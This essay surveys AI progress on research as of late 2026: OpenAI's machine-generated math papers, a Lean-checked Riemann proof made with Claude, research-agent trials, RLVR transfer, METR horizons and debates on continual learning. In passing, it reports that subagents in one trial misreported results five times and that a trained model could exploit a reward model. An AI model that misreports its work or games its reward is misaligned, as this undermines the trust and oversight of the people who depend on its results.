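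OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts used as much, the total was about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per family. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes part of the prompt, which told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved another conjecture, more than 50 years old, after OpenAI told it not to give up. Such instructions contain no mathematics, so if OpenAI's account is accurate, people supplied almost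 none of the structure of these solutions.

Outsiders cannot yet confirm that account. OpenAI did not release the prompts or the compute time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating claims about single prompts as unverified until others can run the model (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

OpenAI had formalised about 42% of the main results in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Readers must find any errors in the rest themselves. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others. Specialists can take weeks to check a single paper, so the low withdrawal rate is weak evidence that the manuscripts nobody has read closely are correct. OpenAI warns that some of the unformalised results could have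 problems. The independent advisory group it consulted about the release stressed that its participation was not an endorsement.

Specialists gave most attention to the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, limit how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard formula's estimate. The Riemann Hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's manuscripts claim only that no zero has a real part above 7/8, or, in a second version, above 11/12. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. A boundary of 7/8 limits the formula's error for that count to roughly 3 × 10⁸⁷, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10⁵⁰, ignoring smaller factors.

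Nobody had previously found a fixed boundary below 1. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose earlier techniques the proof uses, said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct. The manuscript was one of the exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure, and people had edited it to make it readable.

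### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions. He published the proof only as Lean code. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main mathematical library, endorsed a statement certifying the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in it. If the proof is correct, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is also true, whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is correct.

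Anthropic did shorten the proof. Alpöge's original has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The 76,000 figure leaves out comments and blank lines, so the exact ratio depends on how many of those the original contained. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version a day later and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also succeeded. Alpöge later said he had been joking when he remarked that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which many news reports had repeated.

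By late November, the formal proof had passed its checks, but nobody had a complete version in ordinary mathematical prose. Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page explanation with help from several models, but it still had gaps. The Clay Institute had not accepted the solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge did not say in his announcement which version of Claude he had used.

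Alpöge describes about six weeks of joint work. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, where functions replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a function that has a repeated zero at each solution. For instance, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

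Mathematicians confirm a repeated zero by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude instead used theta lifts, existing operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. They linked many lifts in a chain, with each lift standing in for a repetition. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge saying that Claude suggested the chain's length, the square root of *X* for a sum over primes up to *X*. For primes up to a trillion, that means a million lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

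He also wrote that he chose the two ideas to combine and the setting in which to try them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The earliest entry in his timeline is an idea that thezvi traces to OpenAI's October release, so an OpenAI model may have given Claude a starting point. In a press report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Because a specialist supplied part of the structure, this proof is weaker evidence of general problem-solving than its fame suggests, and may be weaker evidence than a single-prompt solution to a lesser problem.

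### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean accepts a theorem only if a small program, the kernel, can confirm that each step of the proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and basic axioms. This rules out the gaps that experts look for in a written proof, but the theorem may still not be the one that was intended. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Lean would accept a trivial proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, as in 10 = 1 + 9.

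For the Riemann Hypothesis, people had already written the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported adding it to Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so Claude had no chance to choose an easier one. Sutherland confirmed that the proof ends in that statement, as Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports. He and other checkers also looked for further ways in which a proof could fool Lean:

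| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| A step does not follow | Every file compiled, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof |
| The code assumes what it should prove | The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| The theorem is not the Riemann Hypothesis | It matches the statement in Mathlib |
| Malicious code interferes with the checker | The checkers read an inert export instead of the source files |
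| The exported proof differs from the published code | A rebuild on an isolated machine gave an identical file of 61.5 billion bytes |

These precautions guard against cheating and software bugs. In an online discussion among the Lean community (2025), one user recalled that when someone proposed trading verified proofs automatically, others immediately found ways to cheat. A bug in one checker is unlikely to occur in another that different people wrote in a different programming language. The groups say that two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. There is still a very small chance that the checkers share a fault, or that mathematicians have missed a mistake in the definitions. James Maynard of the University of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99% before the checks were complete.

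A Lean check does not show who had the ideas or whether they are new, and it does not give anyone an understanding of the proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof exceedingly likely to be correct, but said no human understood it yet. Alpöge conceded that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that his description of those parts came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

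### New concepts or new combinations

Sutton argues that language models recombine existing knowledge and are therefore unlikely to make real discoveries. Mathematicians' judgements of the quasi-Riemann proof support the first claim but count against the second. Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). But specialists had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who found it would immediately win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

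Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, says the quasi-Riemann proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but may have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Training on most of the literature gives a model an advantage at this, as does the ability to pursue an unpromising approach for hours without career risk, and neither advantage requires the model to form a new concept.

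In March, Terence Tao of UCLA was fairly sure that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection, since Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old. But it is too early to be sure. Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof differs greatly from the quasi-Riemann one, and a chain of a million lifts that imitates repeated zeros might turn out to be a concept in its own right.

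The shorter code should make this easier to settle. When mathematicians form a useful concept, they define it and use it in many theorems, including ones unrelated to the original problem. Rubinstein and others can now search the readable version for such definitions. Finding one that Claude introduced and that proves useful elsewhere would be evidence against the claim that a model with fixed weights cannot form new concepts.

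The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, Alpöge's code was not a proof when he released it. The objection matters for what mathematicians want from their subject, but it does not weaken the evidence about problem-solving, because a system can solve a problem by finding a correct argument that is too long for anyone to follow.

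The results also show that experts are poor judges of what a problem requires. In August, Claude improved known results about the zeros of the zeta function, but Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to prove the Riemann hypothesis. About five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Tao thought the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date. The claim that recombination cannot produce major discoveries now looks wrong, at least in mathematics. It is still unclear whether models can supply new conceptual frames, but the question matters less than it did when most people thought the hardest problems required them.

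### Why mathematics suits these models

Checking a formal proof takes very little time compared with finding one. One of the independent checkers accepted the 17-million-line proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another took just under 28 minutes. A company can therefore let a model fail thousands of times and keep only the proofs that pass. The same check can serve as the reward in RLVR, even for theorems that no person has proved. Automatic checking also made it practical to shorten the Riemann proof, because Sernau's team could test each new version without asking experts to reread it.

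Lean explains only part of the success. OpenAI had no formal proof for more than half of its main October results when it published them, yet few errors came to light at first. thezvi notes that the model's reasoning summaries show that it spends much of its effort on verification. It can evidently check many of its own arguments, which is a more general skill than producing attempts for a program to filter. But it does this in mathematics, where each step is objectively valid or invalid.

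Mathematics is also unusual in that nearly everything a researcher needs is available as text, and working on a problem requires no laboratory, customers or cooperation from other people. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models that solve the hardest mathematical problems could still struggle to plan a wedding. A couple may not know what they want until they see a proposed plan, whereas the Riemann hypothesis has had an exact statement since 1859.

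## Research tasks that have no answer key

Most research problems have no exact statement and no automatic way to check a solution, unlike famous open problems in mathematics, which are stated exactly and whose formal proofs a program can check. A researcher starts with a loose question and has to turn it into one that an experiment can test. If an early result is weak, the researcher has to judge whether the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small. Later, they have to decide when the evidence is good enough to stop.

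RLVR can't train these decisions directly, because no program can check whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Expert reviewers can judge this, but they are slow and often disagree. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

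### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps, can do research that has no answer key. They gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, then asked researchers who wrote that paper to grade the result as a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

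One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it started with. People wrote both questions and gave no hints about promising approaches. The agents therefore started with a topic but had to choose the hypotheses, the data and the standard of proof.

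Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for graphics processors, and web access. It could start subagents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents did the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and typeset complete papers. People intervened only to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

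They still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and then concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the choice of experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

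The logs show that both agents went wrong by ending their search early. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The detector agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, and never resumed the search, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

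Failing one small test is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Suppose a new method raises a success rate from 50% to 60%. An experiment with 20 cases for each method would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in ten. With 400 cases each, it would find one about eight times in ten. An agent that drops every idea that fails one small test will therefore discard most of its good ones.

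The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case AI reviews could supply the reward that reinforcement learning lacks on these tasks. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, so before training on its reviews, a developer would have to show that the reviewer accepts good papers.

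Dishonesty does not explain the failures. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

### How far the two cases reach

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate rapidly on its own. These biases could have lowered a borderline score, but they are less likely to have lowered the scores of good papers to 1 and 2. The study's design may also have contributed to the low scores, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question.

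Two papers are too few to represent AI research, much of which consists of improving results on a known measure. The choice of scaffold is a smaller concern, because the agent still made no new contribution when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This time the agent did use real data of the right kind. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

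The models' age is a bigger limitation on the conclusion. Newer models soon did far better on ARC-AGI-3, and they may have improved as quickly at research. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

They also disagree among themselves about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty logic or an inability to let go of an early belief. Better instructions might fix the last problem, but attempts so far have had little success. The team told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had done enough, but the agents still settled early. The team also asked Fable 5 to repair the scaffold using logs from trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, the same mistake the agents had made in their research.

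### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

The lack of a verifier would matter less if training on mathematics and programming also improved work that no program can check. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks that covered mathematics, programming, and subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 3.6 points on the kinds of task they had trained on and lost 1.5 points on other kinds. The average loss would have been about 5 points without one model that gained 46 points on tasks outside its training area.

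Because those models differed in many respects, Hu and colleagues also trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways, each time using GRPO on 40,000 problems. The table shows the change in first-attempt accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training problems | Same kind of task | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| Programming | +4.2 | −1.1 |
| General reasoning | −3.1 | +0.5 |

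The last gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Among the 14 existing models, skill did transfer between mathematics and programming. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the similar patterns of reasoning in the two fields.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found much broader transfer. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base in separate runs of 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the reward. Some runs used a verifier, and others used a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores a whole response without being given the right answer. They measured open-ended ability with two conversation benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares each response with another model's.

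| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 12.9% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

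Training on mathematics with a verifier made the model much better at conversation, but more training of that kind may not improve it much further. Another group's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, also scored about 30% on AlpacaEval. Training on chat with a reward model doubled that score. When Yin and colleagues used a different model as judge, chat training still led mathematics training, but by 13 points instead of 31.

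More surprisingly, chat practice improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did, and 1,000 chat prompts were enough for most of the gain. A model can hardly learn much mathematics from a thousand conversations, so these short runs probably brought out ability the base model already had.

Differences between the starting models may explain why the two studies disagree. Yin and colleagues began with a base model that had never learned to hold a conversation, so almost any reinforcement learning could help it. Most of Hu's models could already follow instructions, so they had less room for this general improvement.

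Neither study tests models on research tasks. Hu's legal and medical questions have answer keys, and a chat benchmark requires a single reply. A reward model might be extended to research proposals, but the model being trained could learn to exploit it, which is why DeepSeek avoided neural graders. Yin's runs lasted only 60 rounds, too few to show whether that would happen.

### Longer tasks with fixed scoring

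Agents have improved quickly on tasks with a defined goal. The best-known measure of this progress is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used 170 tasks in software and research engineering. It estimated each task's length from how long skilled people took if they knew the field but not the particular task. It then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

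By METR's later estimates, that horizon was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. At 80% success, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's horizon as only 4 hours. Taking 16 hours as the exact 50% figure, a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve through both points gives a success rate of 1/(1 + *t*/16) on a task of *t* hours. It implies these limits:

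| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations, but they show how much the horizon depends on the reliability a user needs. A 50% success rate can be useful when tests expose failures immediately. In research, a mistake may go unnoticed and misdirect all the work that follows, so the lower rows matter more.

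According to METR (2026), its suite also contains relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do, and estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Automatic scoring can also overstate what models can do. When METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real programming jobs, 38% of its solutions passed the project maintainers' tests. METR reviewed some of its solutions by hand, and none was good enough to add to the project unchanged. That model is old, but any test that checks only part of what a user wants has the same weakness.

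Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on a problem in alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. In this experiment, which Kirgis and colleagues cite as the work of Wen and colleagues, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. The agents were scored on the trained model's performance and reportedly beat a limited human comparison. They had to find a method, but people had already chosen the problem and defined success. The result is also self-reported, and METR (2026) warns that published AI contributions to optimisation problems are hard to compare with human effort and that developers are more likely to report successes.

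### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

Tasks inside an AI company are messier. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from the company's researchers on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

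The rate also varies greatly with the kind of work. The table includes two figures from the same research, both given in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
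| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Building an environment requires judgement about what to measure, which may help explain the low score. But code for serving models usually has clear tests, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the only source of difficulty.

All these figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. The company also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). The scores exaggerate the improvement if researchers learned to hand over easier work, and understate it if they began handing over harder work.

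People had also specified much of the work in advance. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the use of agents had grown across the stages of research but remained rare for high-level planning.

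Naam uses the company data to challenge forecasts based on METR's horizons. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google estimate.

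Part of that gap arises because the two sources measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold adjustment, a gap of three or four times would remain. Benchmark horizons therefore probably overstate how reliable agents are in everyday research, though by much less than the headline ratios.

Agents can still speed up research without doing the open-ended part. The blogger Zvi describes a METR investigation at Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the key evidence. Even if the estimate is right, the speed-up could come from agents more quickly testing ideas that people choose.

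### Who had the idea?

OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with all of them, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea but found it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

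These accounts are employees' recollections, and credit is hard to divide when an idea develops in conversation. The change that made the idea work may have been routine or the difficult part. Several researchers also said that agents still lacked "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had found the subject and supplied some of the evidence, and Claude may have contributed anything from a decisive inference to a summary of what the group already suspected. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that Claude can do open-ended research.

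Anthropic has also tried to measure research taste directly, with a benchmark for AI safety research called TASTE. Zvi reports that after a shortcut is removed, scores decline over time and some fall below chance, especially those of OpenAI's models. He suggests, as one interpretation, that the models hold a different research philosophy from the one behind the benchmark's answers. Scores below chance fit that interpretation, because a model with no judgement would guess and score close to chance. A model that reliably scores lower must have consistent preferences that differ from the answer key, and the benchmark alone isn't enough to tell whose preferences would lead to better research.

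## Can a model with fixed weights learn new concepts?

People who spend years on a research problem come to understand it in ways they could not at the start. A language model working on the same problem collects notes and results, but its weights stay fixed after training. In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that this difference matters, because a model cannot acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating those who have it.

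### What imitation leaves out

Byrnes's main examples of continual learning are the human brain, AlphaZero, and DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games. Each has a way of choosing its next action and a rule for permanently changing its own weights so that it chooses better later. A 15-year-old can become a world expert by 35, and Byrnes thinks no set of notes could replace those 20 years of learning. He distinguishes continual learning from keeping track of information, as when a chatbot stores a user's favourite colour in a database without gaining a new way of thinking.

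To show why imitation falls short, Byrnes imagines a transformer trained to predict the Atari program's next move as the program learns Breakout over a million steps, from random play to skill. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. It may well copy the play it was trained on, but Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies that were not in its training data, even if its context window (the input it can take into account at once) held all ten million.

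The Atari program improved by changing its weights repeatedly, each change building on the last. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes an input. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible computer program would eventually find the learning algorithm. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set of programs, and Byrnes thinks no transformer found this way will contain a second large learning algorithm that runs for millions of steps. He says the practical way to find out what such an algorithm would learn in a million steps is to run it, and a developer who does that is no longer relying on imitation.

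He accepts that in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its prompt without changing its weights, can mimic a few weight updates. That might be as much as a person learns in a minute.

Byrnes says the argument does not imply that language models are stupid or that they cannot scale to superintelligence. It also does not rule out a method that updates weights during use, which he expects somebody to invent eventually. As first stated, the argument has little bearing on current models, because they are trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. When a reader pointed this out, Byrnes made the broader claim that no training method, including RLVR, will teach a frozen model to learn in this way. The broader claim is the one that bears on general problem-solving, but it is harder to defend because reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that no teacher ever showed.

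### The linear algebra test

Byrnes gave his best-known illustration in the comments under his argument. Suppose a developer trains a language model on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. The developer then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the context window and asks the model to answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or to develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

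He expects this because the concepts build on one another. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points the same way but is three times as long, so mathematicians call (1, 1) an eigenvector of that matrix. A student who understands this can immediately work out that applying the matrix ten times gives (59,049, 59,049), because 3¹⁰ is 59,049. A student who doesn't know what a matrix does to a vector can't understand the definition of an eigenvector, and linear algebra has many more layers of concepts that build on these.

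A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on what the layer below computed for the current token and for earlier ones. Results only move up the stack, so what layer 7 computes about the 12th token cannot reach layer 4 at the 72nd. The number of layers therefore limits the **serial depth** of a single pass, which is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A longer textbook adds computation that runs in parallel, but it does not raise this limit.

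Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 60 layers and needs 10 of them to build each new concept from the previous one. It can then build six concepts, but has no layers left to answer the question. A model that learned the subject in training doesn't have this problem, because its early layers already recognise terms such as "eigenvector".

A model writing a chain of thought runs again for every token, but its weights stay the same. Byrnes regards the chain as a few more pages of textbook, which the model must again make sense of within one pass. If it did not understand the book, it will not understand its own notes on the book. A human student would come to understand the book in weeks or months because her brain changes as she studies, and sentences that meant nothing to her become easy. If she could send her notes back to herself on the first day, they would not save her much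 time.

Byrnes overstates this when he says that the model looks at everything afresh for each token. The KV cache stores activations from earlier tokens, so the upper layers can use what the network has already computed one layer below. Only the lower layers start with almost nothing. But the limit on depth still holds.

### Four replies

Most of the replies accept the limit for a single pass but dispute what follows from it. One argues that notes the model writes can be better than the textbook. Each token the model writes feeds a result from the top of the stack back in at the bottom, so a chain of 1,000 tokens through 60 layers allows up to 60,000 layers in sequence. If the upper layers produce a helpful way of thinking about matrices, the model can write it down, and the lower layers can start from those words. This channel is narrow, because a token carries fewer than 20 bits, while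 the activations for one token at one layer can be thousands of numbers. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain good explanations. His opponent replies that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, try several, and detect when one has not worked. Experiments could test whether any text would enable a given model to understand eigenvectors in one pass.

Another reply denies that learning has to change the weights, because stored activations can do the same job. In a simplified version of attention, the operation by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens, each earlier token *i* leaves behind a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. A new token sends out a query *q* and receives

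Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ · *q*) = (Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ) *q*

The bracket on the right is a matrix that multiplies the input, just as a weight matrix does, and every token the model reads adds to it. If a token leaves the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 5), it adds (0, 5*x*) to the result for any later query (*x*, *y*). Reading therefore changes how the network treats new input. Real attention also rescales the terms, so the match is not exact. The weakness of this reply is that each layer has its own matrix, and those in the lower layers hold little beyond the individual words, so layer 5 still can't use a concept worked out at layer 50. The commenter who proposed the idea also conceded that current models are bad at forming such representations.

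A third reply is that training could find a frozen model that learns well. On a task that lasts days, a model that learns from its early mistakes succeeds more often, so reinforcement learning on long tasks should favour such models. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes rewarding models directly for writing and using good notes, though its author has not tested the idea. The essay also reports that Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up stored notes that are irrelevant to the question, while Claude ignores them. If Ord is right that rewards carry little information, this kind of training will be expensive.

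Some researchers have tried to produce such a learner through algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer (the student) on the full record of another program (the teacher) learning. Byrnes objects that their experiments do not show whether the student learned how to discover things or only learned what the teacher had discovered. Someone who watches a friend beat a difficult opponent on the twentieth try may win on their own second try, but only because the friend has already found the opponent's weak point. One commenter offered a graph in which the student seemed to overtake its teacher, then withdrew the example because the student had probably also trained on the teacher's later, better play. The same commenter pointed to a model trained on randomly generated tasks that adapts to quite different ones, though it does not beat a decent conventional learner on them. Byrnes suggests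 a cleaner test in which the record is cut off well before the teacher stops improving, to see whether the student keeps improving beyond that point.

The remaining reply is that the limit doesn't matter much for automating AI research. Computer science, statistics and deep learning already have well-developed concepts, and much useful work may need only new combinations of them. In mathematics, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis apparently needed only new combinations of existing concepts. So models could take over most of the research at an AI company even if Byrnes is right about fixed weights.

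### Moving the context into the weights

If fixed weights are the obstacle, a developer can change them during use. The old objection was catastrophic interference, in which training on a new task destroys a network's ability at earlier ones. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, large pretrained models suffer from this much less than the small networks in which researchers first studied it. The article describes language models as weakest at cumulative learning, where each subject makes the next one easier. It adds that there is no known general method for carrying what a model has learned in one context over to others.

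**Context distillation** is one way of trying. The same model plays teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the document. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

KL( *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ‖ *p*′(*y* | *x*) )

Here *c* is the document, *x* a question and *y* an answer. *p* gives the teacher's probabilities and *p*′ the student's. KL measures how far apart they are, and is zero when they agree. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 90% after reading the document and the student gives it 10%, training pushes the student towards 90%. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to skills, with a teacher that sees an expert's demonstration and a student that practises without it.

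Running this training separately for every document is slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, trains a second network to predict the result of that training. This network reads a document once and, in less than a second, produces an adapter, a small correction to the model's weights. The adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product is added to a full-sized weight matrix. For a weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, an adapter of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The method cuts a long document into chunks, and each chunk adds 8 to the rank.

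The first experiment tested whether a 2-billion-parameter model could recall a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text after the text was removed. The second network had trained on passages of at most 256 tokens, yet recall stayed nearly perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times what the model can read directly. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it gets when given the passage.

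These tests measure recall and comprehension, and Byrnes does not count the method as real continual learning. It may fall short because its formula trains the student to imitate a teacher that has the document in its context. If the teacher makes errors when interpreting a linear algebra textbook, training puts the same errors into the student's weights.

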